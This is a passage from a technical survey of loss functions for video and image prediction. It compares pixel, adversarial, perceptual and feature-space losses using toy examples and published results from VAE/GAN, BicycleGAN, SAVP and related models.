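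Sülün observed that, in a video of a slow-moving container ship, the adversarial network tended to put sharp patterns on surfaces that were smooth in the original. Such errors can build up when a model uses its own predictions as input. Mathieu and colleagues report that, after several such steps, their adversarial predictions were much sharper than the others and still looked realistic, but no longer resembled the true video.

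### Later tests with and without the adversarial term

Shouno (2020), in *Photo-Realistic Video Prediction on Natural Videos of Largely Changing Frames*, trained the same network with four combinations of losses on videos from a moving car. One of the losses, a layer loss, measures error on network activations, much as LPIPS does. The test videos came from a different city and camera.

| Loss | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS × 100 (lower is better) |
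|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.923 | 4.30 |
| Absolute error + adversarial | 0.923 | 4.09 |
| Absolute error + layer loss | 0.917 | 3.52 |
| Absolute error + layer loss + adversarial | 0.916 | 3.61 |
| Copy of the last frame | 0.775 | 5.23 |

Without the layer loss, the adversarial term improved LPIPS by about 5% and left SSIM unchanged. With the layer loss, it made both scores slightly worse, and Shouno could not see a difference between the resulting frames. The next frame from a car's camera is usually fairly predictable, which leaves little for an adversarial loss to correct. When the models predicted ten frames in a row from their own output, the version with all three losses had the best LPIPS. This result fits the idea that an adversarial loss helps more as the possible futures diverge, although the loss may just keep small blurs from accumulating.

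To avoid unstable training, Shouno trained the generator alone, then the discriminator alone, and then both together, with eight discriminator steps for each generator step.

Lee and colleagues tested the adversarial term on the much less predictable BAIR robot videos. They compared a VAE, a GAN with random input and a combination of the two, all with the same generator. The GAN fooled human judges most often and the VAE least often, with the combined model about halfway between. But the GAN's samples were much less varied. When the arm touched a jar, Denton and Fergus's VAE blurred the jar, while both adversarial models kept it sharp.

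The combined model also addresses the mixed frames that a VAE produces when a draw from the prior lands between two posteriors. Lee and colleagues used two discriminators, one for videos decoded from the encoder's codes and one for videos decoded from random draws. The second can reject the mixed frames. The model still failed in some cases, including one where the robot arm disappeared from the video and another where an object smeared away in the later frames.

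## Losses measured on the layers of a network

A layer loss compares the activations that a predicted frame and the recorded one produce inside a network, whereas an adversarial loss does not compare the two frames. When several futures are possible, the prediction that minimizes a layer loss is still a compromise between them, unless they all produce the same activations.

### Three losses with overlapping names

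Researchers use the names perceptual loss, feature loss and feature matching for three different calculations.

A perceptual loss uses a network whose weights stay fixed. *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* (2016) defines it as the squared distance between the activations of the two images, divided by the number of activations. If $\phi_j$ stands for the activations at layer $j$, with $C_j$ channels, height $H_j$ and width $W_j$, then

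$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{C_j H_j W_j}\,\big\|\phi_j(\hat y) - \phi_j(y)\big\|_2^2.$$

The fixed network is usually VGG, which learned to classify photographs. LPIPS belongs to the same family.

A discriminator can take the place of the fixed network. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis and Semantic Manipulation with Conditional GANs*, did this to turn label maps, which mark each pixel as road, car, tree and so on, into photographs. For a discriminator with $T$ layers and $N_i$ activations at layer $i$, their loss is

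$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{1}{N_i}\,\big\|D^{(i)}(x,y) - D^{(i)}(x,G(x))\big\|_1.$$

Here $x$ is the label map. In video prediction it would be the past frames. Wang and colleagues call this a feature matching loss.

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, had already used the name feature matching for something else. Their generator has to match only the average activations of real images at one layer $f$ of the discriminator:

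$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} = \big\|\mathbb{E}_{y}\, f(y) - \mathbb{E}_{z}\, f(G(z))\big\|_2^2.$$

| Loss | Network | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual loss | Fixed | Each prediction with its own true frame |
| Discriminator-layer loss | Discriminator, still training | Each prediction with its own true frame |
| Average feature matching | Discriminator, still training | The average over generated frames with the average over real ones |

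Paired and average comparisons treat multiple possible futures differently. For the strip with two equally likely places, let $f$ consist of the two pixel values and the sum of their squares. Over many real strips, these features average $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. A generator that draws each place half the time matches these averages exactly, so its loss is zero. The superposition has a loss of 0.25 because its squares add up to only 0.5, and a white pixel that is always at A has a loss of 0.5. Average matching can therefore favour a generator that produces both futures, whereas a paired loss penalises it because a sampled future often differs from the recorded one.

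Matching average features does not tie a prediction to its own past. If the features $f$ depend only on the predicted frame, a generator could swap the futures of two clips without changing the loss. Salimans and colleagues introduced the method for generating single images, mainly to stop the generator from overtraining against the current discriminator. It stabilised training, but people could easily tell the handwritten digits it produced from real ones. When a different technique let the discriminator compare several images at once, people could tell generated digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

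### Averaging features instead of pixels

Write $f(y)$ for the activations that a frame produces at the chosen layer. For a paired squared error, the expected loss of a prediction $a$ splits in the same way as it does for pixels:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|f(y)-f(a)\|^2 \mid x\big] = V_f(x) + \big\|\mathbb{E}[f(y) \mid x] - f(a)\big\|^2.$$

$V_f$ is the total variance of the activations over the possible futures. The best prediction is the frame whose activations come closest to the average activations. Because $f$ is not linear, this frame usually differs from the average of the futures, and it can be sharp. If all the possible futures produce the same activations, each of them is a perfect prediction under this loss.

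Suppose a layer has one feature, the sum of all the pixels on the strip. The sum is 1 whether the object is at A or at B, and it is also 1 for the superposition, so this layer does not distinguish a superposition from a real future. If the feature is the sum of the squared pixels instead, it is still 1 for both real futures but 0.5 for the superposition. Predicting a white pixel at A then gives no error, even when the object appears at B, while predicting the superposition gives an error of 0.25.

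*Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* also describes a style loss, which compares how strongly each pair of channels is active together. It ignores where things are because this measure is summed over all positions. In the simplest case, a single channel holds the pixels themselves, and the measure is the sum of their squares.

Some wrong frames also have the right sum of squares. Two ghosts at 71% brightness do, because $0.707^2$ is about 0.5, and so does a single white pixel in a place where the object never appears. Only frames with exactly one white pixel have both the right sum and the right sum of squares, but that pixel can be anywhere.

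Adding a small amount of squared pixel error to the loss makes A and B the best places for a white pixel, since its expected pixel error is 1 there and 2 anywhere else. If the pixel error has too much weight, the superposition becomes the best prediction again. With weight $w$, the superposition's total loss is $0.25 + 0.5w$ and that of a white pixel at A is $w$, so a white pixel at A or B is better only when $w$ is below 0.5.

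In a convolutional network, each activation responds mainly to one region of the image. We can imitate this by dividing the strip into windows and taking the sum of squares in each one. If A and B are in the same window, the sharp choice still has no error. If they are in different windows, the features of the two futures are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Two ghosts at 71% brightness match this average, and their expected error is half that of a single white pixel. The loss therefore favors a blend of the two futures again, with brighter ghosts than squared pixel error gives.

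| Prediction | Squared pixel error | Layer error, sum of pixels | Layer error, sum of squares | Layer error, sum of squares with A and B in separate windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition (two ghosts at 50%) | **0.5** | **0** | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Two ghosts at 71% | 0.586 | 0.172 | **0** | **0.5** |
| White pixel at A | 1 | **0** | **0** | 1 |
| White pixel near A, where no future has one | 2 | **0** | **0** | 1 |
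| Black strip | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bold marks the lowest error in each column. Even when the loss uses both sums in each window, the best frame still has two ghosts at 63% brightness, with about half the expected error of a single white pixel.

Wang and colleagues use absolute error, for which the best value for each activation is its median. If the object is equally likely to appear in any of three windows, the best prediction is therefore black, as it was for pixels.

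A layer loss can therefore keep a prediction sharp when the uncertainty is small compared with the region each activation covers. It works better for grass or zebra stripes that may shift by a pixel or two than for a ball that may fall to either side of a post.

### Shifted objects in deep layers

Activations in later layers depend on larger regions of the image, so they might tolerate larger movements. Sjögren, Pihlgren and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics* with images made for the purpose. In five of these, the researchers moved a detailed region across a plain background. A measure passed if it rated the shifted image as closer to the original than each of seven reference images, six of a single colour and one of random pixels.

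In tests by Sjögren and colleagues, comparing pixels failed on all five images. Comparing activations position by position, as perceptual losses normally do, also failed on all five with each of the three classification networks they tried. In every case, at least one blank or random image came out closer than the right object in the wrong place. Squared pixel error is likewise lower for a black strip than for one with a misplaced white pixel. Sjögren and colleagues found that strong activations stayed near the part of the image that caused them, even in the later layers.

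Two other ways of comparing activations passed all five tests. One averages each channel over all positions, and the other sorts each channel's activations by size. But ignoring position causes other errors. When Sjögren and colleagues changed the background colour or added stains without changing the object, the averaged comparison recognised the image in only one to three cases out of five, depending on the network, while the position-by-position comparison recognised it in three to five. The sum of the two kinds of measure again failed on nearly all the shifted images.

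The test used only five images, and it does not show how small a shift would have passed. Still, three networks failed in the same way, so a standard perceptual loss is unlikely to treat two distant positions of an object as equivalent.

### The VAE/GAN

Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, replaced a VAE's pixel loss with an error on a discriminator's layer. The model has an encoder, a discriminator and a third network that serves as both the VAE's decoder and the GAN's generator. One training step works as follows:

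1. The encoder turns a batch of real images $y$ into codes $z$, with the usual KL term.
2. The decoder rebuilds each image as $\hat y$. The discriminator processes $y$ and $\hat y$, and the squared difference between their activations at one layer, $D_l$, gives the layer loss:
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} = \tfrac12\,\big\|D_l(y) - D_l(\hat y)\big\|_2^2.$$
3. The decoder also generates images $\hat y_p$ from codes drawn at random from the prior. The discriminator has to tell both kinds of output from real images, so its loss is
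$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\ln D(y) - \ln\big(1-D(\hat y)\big) - \ln\big(1-D(\hat y_p)\big).$$
4. Each network takes a gradient step on its own combination of these losses.

| Network | Loss that its gradient step lowers |
|---|---|
| Encoder | $D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}$ |
| Decoder | $\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} - \mathcal{L}_D$ |
| Discriminator | $\mathcal{L}_D$ |

The weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between reproducing the original image and fooling the discriminator. The discriminator must not receive the gradient of the layer loss, because it could reduce that loss to zero by setting all its activations to zero. Larsen and colleagues also kept the adversarial gradient away from the encoder because this gave better results.

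With the layer loss, where the posteriors of two images overlap, the decoder's target is the weighted mean of the images' activations instead of their pixels, with the same weights as before. The scale of the activations also affects how much the posteriors overlap. Making all the activations ten times larger would make the layer loss 100 times larger relative to the KL term, which is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by 100. The adversarial loss adds a check on images generated from the prior, so the discriminator can reject mixtures that rarely occur among the reconstructions.

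Larsen and colleagues compared four models on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces, scaled to 64 by 64 pixels:

- The plain VAE, trained with squared pixel error, drew the middle of the face sharply but blurred everything further out. CelebA lines up its photographs by landmarks on the face, so eyes and mouths are always in nearly the same place, while hair and backgrounds are not.
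- A VAE trained with the layer loss alone, on the discriminator of a GAN they had trained beforehand, was sharper away from the centre. But its images had severe noisy artefacts, and some reconstructions had patches of blue patterns.
- The full VAE/GAN produced sharper images with more natural textures.
- A plain GAN produced images of similar quality but has no encoder, so it could not reconstruct a given photograph.

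The plain VAE's images were blurry where corresponding details did not line up, which fits the pixel-averaging account well. Larsen and colleagues attribute the noise in the layer-loss images to the discriminator's heavy downsampling, which halves the resolution three times before the comparison. They also suspect that the layer loss can fall to zero for some patterns, such as the blue ones, so training does not discourage the decoder from producing them.

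"Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric" compares generated images by eye and also reports a numerical test. A VAE, a GAN and a VAE/GAN were trained to generate faces with given attributes, such as glasses or a beard, and another network estimated the attributes from the generated faces. The mean squared error between the requested and estimated attributes was 22.4 for the VAE/GAN, 27.6 for the VAE and 27.9 for the GAN, compared with 14.2 for real photographs. The GAN's images looked sharper than the VAE's but matched the requested attributes no better.

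### Combining layer, adversarial and pixel losses

Dosovitskiy and Brox developed a similar method at about the same time, but they measured the layer loss on a separate network, which they call the comparator. Their full loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{feat}}\,\|C(\hat y) - C(y)\|_2^2 \;-\; \lambda_{\text{adv}} \ln D(\hat y) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{img}}\,\|\hat y - y\|_2^2.$$

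$C$ stands for the comparator's activations. The layer loss preserves the details that the comparator responds to, the adversarial loss keeps the image realistic, and the pixel loss stabilises training.

The layer loss is not enough by itself, because a classification network discards much of the information in an image. Many different images therefore produce the same activations, and most of them look nothing like photographs. A generator trained only to match the activations can output any of these images, and its output usually contains fine-grained noise. In the strip example, four grey pixels at half brightness have the same sum of squares as one white pixel, so both give the same loss. The adversarial loss penalizes such images because they do not occur in the data.

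One experiment trained autoencoders to compress 64-by-64-pixel images into 512 numbers and rebuild them. It measured the reconstruction error as a percentage of the average distance between two random test images. It also trained a simple linear classifier on the 512 numbers to recognise what was in the image.

| Training loss | Reconstruction error | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.3% | 34.6% |
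| Absolute error | 15.7% | 35.7% |
| Three-part loss, Exemplar-CNN comparator | 19.8% | 50.1% |
| Three-part loss, AlexNet comparator | 21.5% | 52.3% |

The three-part loss gave less accurate pixels but sharper images, and its codes held more information about the content. Labels cannot explain most of this gain. AlexNet learned from labelled photographs and could have passed information about the labels to the codes, but Exemplar-CNN learned without class labels and did almost as well.

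Each comparator also led to its own kind of error. AlexNet's first layer moves across the image in steps of four pixels, and generators trained with it produced images with damaged fine details, such as flower petals and the sails of a ship. Exemplar-CNN had been trained to be insensitive to changes of colour, and generators trained with it produced slightly wrong colours. If a comparator is insensitive to some feature of an image, only the other two loss terms train the generator to reproduce that feature.

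A harder experiment is closer to predicting an uncertain future. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a generator to recover a photograph from the activations in one of AlexNet's last layers, where many photographs produce nearly the same activations. They then removed parts of the loss:

- With the pixel loss alone, the generator averaged all the possible photographs into a smooth blur.
- With the pixel and adversarial losses, the images were sharp but did not show the objects in the original. Any realistic image that roughly fits the blurry average satisfies both terms.
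- With the layer and pixel losses, the images were very noisy.
- With the layer and adversarial losses, the images were good apart from artefacts at the borders, and training was less stable.

With the pixel loss alone, the error was 46% on pixels and 79% on activations. With the full loss, it was 55% on pixels and 48% on activations. Each loss did better on the measure closest to it, so these errors don't show which images are better.

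Dosovitskiy and Brox also tried using the discriminator's layers as the comparator, as Larsen and colleagues had done, but could not get satisfactory results. This may be because their photographs covered many kinds of objects, while Larsen and colleagues used aligned faces. Dosovitskiy and Brox's experiments were only preliminary, and Wang and colleagues later used discriminator layers successfully on street scenes.

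Wang and colleagues showed people two images made from the same label map and asked which looked more natural. Their full model used an adversarial loss and both kinds of paired layer loss. People preferred it to a model with only the adversarial loss 68.6% of the time, and to a model without the VGG loss 58.9% of the time. These results suggest that paired layer losses improve images even when an adversarial loss already makes them sharp. In Shouno's tests on driving videos, a layer loss improved LPIPS more than an adversarial loss did, although LPIPS is itself measured on network layers. Autoencoders in current video generators commonly use layer losses too.

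### Predicting features instead of frames

Networks trained with a layer loss still output a frame. Other models predict the activations themselves, and a separate decoder turns these into a picture, a depth map or the outline of an object. The predicted activations do not have to match those of any possible frame, so squared error can lead these models to predict exactly the conditional mean of the features.

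This mean can look sharp. Suppose an encoder describes the strip with a single number, the position of the white pixel, and A and B are at positions 20 and 80. The mean is 50, which a decoder would draw as a sharp white pixel where the object never appears.

In *Hierarchical Long-term Video Prediction without Supervision*, Wichers, Villegas and colleagues (2018) used an encoder to describe each frame of a person moving around a room with 64 numbers, and trained a recurrent network to predict these numbers with squared error. The decoder was trained only on encodings of real frames, so it did not learn to draw blurry people when the future was uncertain. Its pictures stayed sharp for longer than those of a model trained directly on pixels, but the person sometimes disappeared. Wichers and colleagues describe the predictions as blurry in encoding space.

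They then added an adversarial loss on sequences of encodings and a random input to the predictor, while keeping some of the squared error. The person disappeared less often and usually came back later. Human raters compared both versions with the model of Finn and colleagues on videos of about 20 seconds:

| Version | Rated better than Finn and colleagues' model | Same | Rated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
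| Squared error on encodings | 46.4% | 40.7% | 12.9% |
| With adversarial loss and random input | 73.9% | 13.2% | 12.9% |

The gain came entirely from comparisons that had been ties. The second version also had the random input and started from a trained copy of the first, so the gain is not due to the adversarial loss alone.

More recent models predict the features of large networks already trained on images. In *VFMF*, Boduljak, Lan and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to predict the features of DINO, a network that learned from images without labels. One was an existing regression model that outputs a single prediction. The other was their own model, which compresses the features and then uses flow matching to turn random noise into a sample over several steps. They tested both on simulated scenes of colliding objects. For each scene, they generated 64 futures in which the objects had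 the same starting positions but different velocities, which a single frame cannot show.

A decoder then outlined the moving objects in the predicted features. The scores below give the overlap between predicted and true outlines as a percentage of their combined area.

| Past frames | Regression | Average of 64 samples | Best of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 47.8 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 21.7 | 38.0 |
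| 3 | 20.0 | 27.8 | 43.7 |
| 4 | 25.8 | 31.9 | 46.6 |

For the middle column, Boduljak and colleagues averaged the features of all 64 samples before decoding. With one past frame, averaging reduced their model's score almost to that of regression. The samples came from the same network and passed through the same decoder in both cases, so averaging alone can nearly erase the moving objects from the features. However, the last column overstates the quality of a typical sample, because picking the best one requires knowing the true future.

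With two or more past frames, the velocities are visible and the future is nearly determined. The averaged samples still score much lower than the best one, so the model's samples must vary more than the real futures do. Part of the gap in those rows therefore comes from what the network has not learned.

On real street videos with one past frame, the average of 32 flow-matching samples scored 30.9 on movable objects such as cars and people, compared with 28.6 for the best single sample and 22.0 for regression. An average can beat every sample because there is only one recorded future to compare with. But regression should also produce the average, so averaging alone cannot explain why regression scored about 9 points lower. One likely reason is that the regression model feeds its own averaged features into the next step, while the flow-matching model continues each sample separately and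 averages only at the end.

Porcher, Carion and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling*, built a test that does not penalise a model for choosing a different possible future. Two shapes move inside a box, and whenever one hits a wall, it either bounces normally or goes back the way it came, with equal probability, so every future that could follow a given past can be listed. A decoder reads the positions of the shapes from the predicted features, and the precision error is the distance from these positions to the nearest possible future.

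| Model | Precision error |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, same architecture as the flow-matching model | 15.7 |
| Earlier model that samples features | 14.5 |
| Flow-matching model of Porcher and colleagues | 4.35 |
| True future features | 1.01 |

A model that always picked one valid future would score close to 1, so the deterministic model's predictions were usually far from every valid future. The earlier sampling model did little better, so random input does not guarantee valid futures. Porcher and colleagues attribute its poor result to a design unsuited to features with hundreds of channels. On real driving videos decoded into pixels, their own model had an FVD of 87.3, compared with 152.4 for the deterministic one.

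Averaging also affects joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting the encoding of a future frame instead of its pixels. *VJEPA* (2026) points out that their standard training objective makes the same Gaussian assumption as squared error on pixels, so it also leads to predicting the conditional mean. *Branch-JEPA* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows that cosine distance, which compares only directions, leads to predicting the direction of that mean. Other losses lead to different summaries of the possible futures, but each summary is still a single point.

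Averaging possible futures can be dangerous when a robot uses the prediction to plan. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a robot that may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes goes straight through it. The average can also hide a rare accident, because the penalty a planner assigns to the average future is generally different from the average penalty over the possible futures.

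A single predicted encoding can carry some information about several futures. Song and colleagues tested this on recorded traffic, with networks that predicted a road user's path over the next six seconds. One version predicted six separate encodings and decoded each into a path. Another, with the same number of parameters, predicted one encoding and decoded it into six paths. The version with separate encodings preserved only about 10% more distinct futures, so the other version's decoder had learned to recover most of the alternatives from a single encoding.

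## Producing several sharp futures instead of one

A generator needs a random input to produce different futures from the same past. Generators trained on a pixel loss and an adversarial loss together usually ignore this input. Mathieu and colleagues trained their video predictor with and without noise and saw no difference. The generator in pix2pix, a widely used network that turns one kind of image into another, also ignored the noise, and its developers removed the noise input.

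In *Toward Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) added the noise back to pix2pix and generated several aerial photographs from each street map. The average LPIPS distance between photographs generated from the same map was 0.013, compared with 0.262 between real photographs of different places, so changing the noise had almost no effect on the output.

### The conflict between pixel and adversarial losses

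Lee, Ha and Kim argue that the pixel loss is a cause of this. The expected squared error of a random output includes the variance of the output itself, so it can reach its minimum only if that variance is zero. The adversarial loss reaches its minimum only if the outputs have the same distribution as the data, and therefore the same variance. The two requirements are

$$\operatorname{Var}_z\big(G(x,z)\big) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{Var}_z\big(G(x,z)\big) = \operatorname{Var}(y \mid x).$$

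If more than one future is possible, $\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x)$ is greater than zero, so no generator can be optimal for both losses. On the strip, with an ideal discriminator and the original adversarial loss, the values are:

| Generator | Odds 0.5 / 0.5: squared error | Odds 0.5 / 0.5: adversarial loss | Odds 0.6 / 0.4: squared error | Odds 0.6 / 0.4: adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
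| Superposition | **0.5** | 0 | **0.48** | 0 |
| Always the likelier place (or either, if equal) | 1 | −0.955 | 0.8 | −1.059 |
| Place drawn from the true probabilities | 1 | **−1.386** | 0.96 | **−1.386** |

At equal odds, the superposition has the lowest squared error, and committing to one place has the same error as sampling both. At odds of 0.6 and 0.4, the superposition still has the lowest error, but committing to the likelier place has a lower error than sampling (0.8 versus 0.96). The adversarial loss is lowest for sampling and second lowest for committing, because every frame that committing produces is a real future.

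In theory, the pixel loss only biases the generator's sampling towards likelier futures, so the conflict does not by itself make the generator deterministic. Suppose the total loss is squared error plus $\lambda$ times the adversarial loss. When the two places are equally likely, the best generator draws each half the time once $\lambda$ is above about 0.72. When their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it draws the likelier place 76% of the time if $\lambda$ is 1 and 65% if $\lambda$ is 4. It never drops the other place completely, because an ideal discriminator gives a real future a higher score the rarer it is among the generated frames.

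Real generators do collapse completely, so there must be other causes. *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis* (2019) argues that the generator is likely to concentrate on the past frames, or any other image given as context, because they are large and structured while the noise input is not. The adversarial loss may also do little to prevent collapse. *Conditional Generative Modeling via Learning the Latent Space* (2020) cites a result that adversarial training can come close to equilibrium even when the generator covers very few of the possible outcomes.

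*Stacked Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) points out that letting the discriminator compare several images at once, as Salimans and colleagues did, does not obviously help here. A batch contains outputs for many different pasts, so it looks varied even if each past has only one output.

Experiments by Lee, Ha and Kim suggest that the pixel loss is one of several reasons samples lack variety. They used a loss that encourages variety to train pix2pix to turn label maps into street scenes, then added an ordinary pixel loss with a weight between 0 and 100. The higher the weight, the less the samples varied. But in a simpler test with eight clusters of points on a plane, a GAN trained without a pixel loss generated points in only one cluster, and adding squared error did not fix this.

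Absolute error allows an exception when the two places on the strip are equally likely. Every mixture of the two futures then has an expected absolute error of 1, so a generator that samples both places is optimal for both losses. The exception disappears as soon as one place is more likely than the other. Lee, Ha and Kim give an equivalent example, a single number that is equally likely to be −1 or 1. They expect such cases to be very rare in natural images, because every possible value would have to be a median.

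Paired layer losses have the same problem, because they also compare each sample with the one recorded image. The street-scene model of Wang and colleagues uses a loss on discriminator layers instead of pixels. Yang, Hong and colleagues tested it with random input in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) and measured a diversity of 0.00.

### Applying the pixel loss to an average

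If squared error leads to the mean, one solution is to use it only for the mean. Lee, Ha and Kim call their version moment reconstruction. For each input, the generator produces $K$ samples from different random draws. The discriminator judges every sample separately, but the pixel loss applies only to their average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MR}} = \Big\|\,y - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(x,z_k)\Big\|^2.$$

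On the strip with equal odds, a generator that always draws A still has an expected error of 1. One that samples both places equally often has an average close to $(0.5, 0.5)$, so its error falls to $0.5(1 + 1/K)$, or 0.55 with ten samples. The pixel loss is now lower for the generator with more variety. A slight bias towards the likelier place remains because the average of a few samples is random. At odds of 0.6 and 0.4 with ten samples, the loss is lowest among sharp generators when the likelier place appears 61% of the time.

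A generator that always outputs the superposition also has the right average, so the adversarial loss is still needed to keep the samples sharp. When Lee, Ha and Kim removed this loss, the samples hardly varied and looked almost the same as the predicted mean.

This loss can be unstable early in training, because the recorded future $y$ is a random draw. Lee, Ha and Kim therefore developed a second version with a separate predictor, which is nearly identical to the generator but takes no random input. They train the predictor on real data to estimate the mean and variance of each pixel. They then freeze it and train the generator so that the average of its samples matches the predicted mean. Some variants also match the variance.

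The experiments covered three tasks: turning label maps into street scenes, enlarging small photographs of faces, and filling in a missing part of a face. Each task used 300 inputs, with 20 images generated from each. Diversity is the average LPIPS distance between images from the same input. For realism, 33 people saw each image for a second or less and said whether it was real. The realism score runs from 0, when people make no mistakes, to 1, when they cannot tell real images from generated ones.

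| Task | Loss | Realism | Diversity | Diversity of random real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | Usual pixel loss | 0.22 | 0.004 | 0.559 |
| Street scenes | Mean of samples, no predictor | 0.54 | 0.299 | 0.559 |
| Street scenes | Mean, with predictor | 0.49 | 0.519 | 0.559 |
| Street scenes | Mean and variance, with predictor | 0.44 | 0.388 | 0.559 |
| Enlarging faces | Usual pixel loss | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.290 |
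| Enlarging faces | Mean and variance, with predictor | 0.52 | 0.050 | 0.290 |
| Filling in faces | Usual pixel loss | 0.28 | 0.004 | 0.426 |
| Filling in faces | Mean and variance, with predictor | 0.33 | 0.060 | 0.426 |

All the networks in the table received noise, and with the usual pixel loss they all ignored it. The new losses made the outputs vary with the noise in every task, but the gain in variety was much smaller for faces, and realism fell slightly when the task was to enlarge them. A small photograph already determines most of what the large one should look like, so enlarged faces should vary less, which explains some of the difference.

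The best diversity score for street scenes may even be too high, since it is close to the distance between random real images, although all the samples have to fit the same label map. The result also depends on the variant. Lee, Ha and Kim tried five variants on street scenes besides the three in the table, four of them based on absolute error and the median. Their realism scores were between 0.14 and 0.20, no better than with the usual loss.

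Many different distributions have the same mean and variance at each pixel. Suppose a video shows two balls, each balanced on its own post, and either both fall left or both fall right, with equal probability. A generator that lets them fall independently produces the same mean frame and the same pixel variances, but in half its videos the balls fall in opposite directions. Only the discriminator can correct this error. Lee, Ha and Kim suggest matching covariances as a next step, and they list video prediction among the tasks they had not yet tried.

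### Latent codes from the recorded future

Another solution is to give the generator information about the future that the pixel loss will compare its output with. In a VAE, the encoder puts this information into $z$ during training, so the generator can reproduce the recorded future without averaging over the possible ones. Lee, Ha and Kim accept that their argument may not apply to such models.

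Zhu and colleagues built an image model of this kind, BicycleGAN, which trains the generator in two directions. In one, an encoder turns the real output image into a code, and the generator has to rebuild the image from the input and the code. In the other, the generator starts from a random code, and the encoder has to recover that code from the generated image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{code}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|z - E\big(G(x,z)\big)\big\|_1.$$

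If the generator ignores $z$, nobody can recover it from the image, so this loss penalises collapse directly. This second direction has no pixel loss, because an image from a random code doesn't have to resemble the recorded one. Zhu and colleagues tested the parts separately on maps and aerial photographs. They showed human judges a real image and a generated one and asked which was fake.

| Training | Judges fooled | Diversity |
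|---|---|---|
| Noise added to pix2pix | 27.9% | 0.013 |
| Encoder without a KL term | 13.6% | 0.204 |
| Encoder with a KL term | 24.9% | 0.096 |
| The same, with a discriminator on random codes too | 29.2% | 0.098 |
| Random codes and code recovery only | 29.2% | 0.090 |
| BicycleGAN | 34.3% | 0.110 |

The encoder without a KL term had by far the highest diversity and the lowest realism. Nothing kept its codes close to the prior, so random draws often landed where the generator had never trained. Zhu and colleagues warn that a high diversity score may just reflect unnatural images. Code recovery alone also failed in some cases, and about 15% of its outputs showed the same image regardless of the map. If the encoder and generator train on the recovery loss together, they can hide the code in the image without making a meaningful difference to it, so Zhu and colleagues kept the encoder fixed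 for that step.

BicycleGAN did less well in Lee, Ha and Kim's street-scene test, scoring 0.191 for diversity and 0.16 for realism, lower than pix2pix with noise.

Lee and colleagues brought the approach to video in SAVP (stochastic adversarial video prediction). Their generator is a recurrent network that mostly moves pixels from earlier frames and can also draw new ones. It receives a fresh code of eight numbers at every time step. During training, the codes come from two sources:

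1. The encoder receives each pair of neighbouring frames from the real video and outputs a distribution over the code for the step between them. The generator decodes a draw from it, and absolute error compares the result with the recorded frames. A discriminator, $D^{\text{VAE}}$, also judges the video.
2. The prior, a standard Gaussian, supplies random codes. The generator decodes them into another video, which only a second discriminator, $D$, judges.

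The generator and the encoder train to minimise the total

$$\underbrace{\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} + A(D^{\text{VAE}})}_{\text{codes from the encoder}} \;+\; \underbrace{A(D)}_{\text{random codes}},$$

where $A$ is the adversarial loss, which each discriminator trains to maximise.

The pixel loss $\mathcal{L}_1$ applies only to videos generated from codes that contain information about the recorded future. Videos generated from random codes can therefore show any realistic future without a penalty for differing from the recorded one.

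Both discriminators process the whole video at once. Lee and colleagues also trained an existing GAN, which generates videos without past frames, on the BAIR robot videos. When its discriminator judged only patches, the GAN sometimes produced a scene with two robot arms, although no real video has two. The researchers did not see this with a discriminator that judged whole images. The strip predicts this failure when each patch is too small to contain both places.

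To see what each part contributes, Lee and colleagues compared SAVP with a VAE-only version and a GAN-only version. The GAN-only version kept a pixel loss but applied it to videos from random codes, the combination that Lee, Ha and Kim criticise. The models received two frames on BAIR and ten on KTH, which contains videos of people walking, waving and so on, and all trained to predict the next ten frames. Lee and colleagues measured realism with the real-or-fake test described earlier. For accuracy, they drew 100 samples per test video, continued them to 28 frames on BAIR and 30 on KTH, and scored the sample closest to the recorded future.

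On BAIR, the GAN-only version's samples looked the most realistic but varied little. SAVP's realism fell between that of the GAN-only and VAE-only versions, and its diversity was comparable to that of the best VAEs. Lee and colleagues also averaged 100 samples from each model. The arm moves at random, so it should fade out of the average over time. It did for SAVP and the VAE, but not for the GAN-only version, whose samples nearly all showed the same movement.

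On KTH, SAVP's predictions were the most realistic, well ahead of the GAN-only version's. But they were much less diverse than the VAE-only version's, so adding the adversarial loss reduced variety on this data. The VAE-only version was also the most accurate variant on all three measures. A deterministic version was nearly as accurate, and Lee and colleagues suspect this is because ten frames of someone walking or waving leave little uncertainty about the next few. The adversarial loss did help preserve small details. In a video of a person waving, the limbs gradually disappeared from the VAE-only version's prediction but remained in SAVP's.

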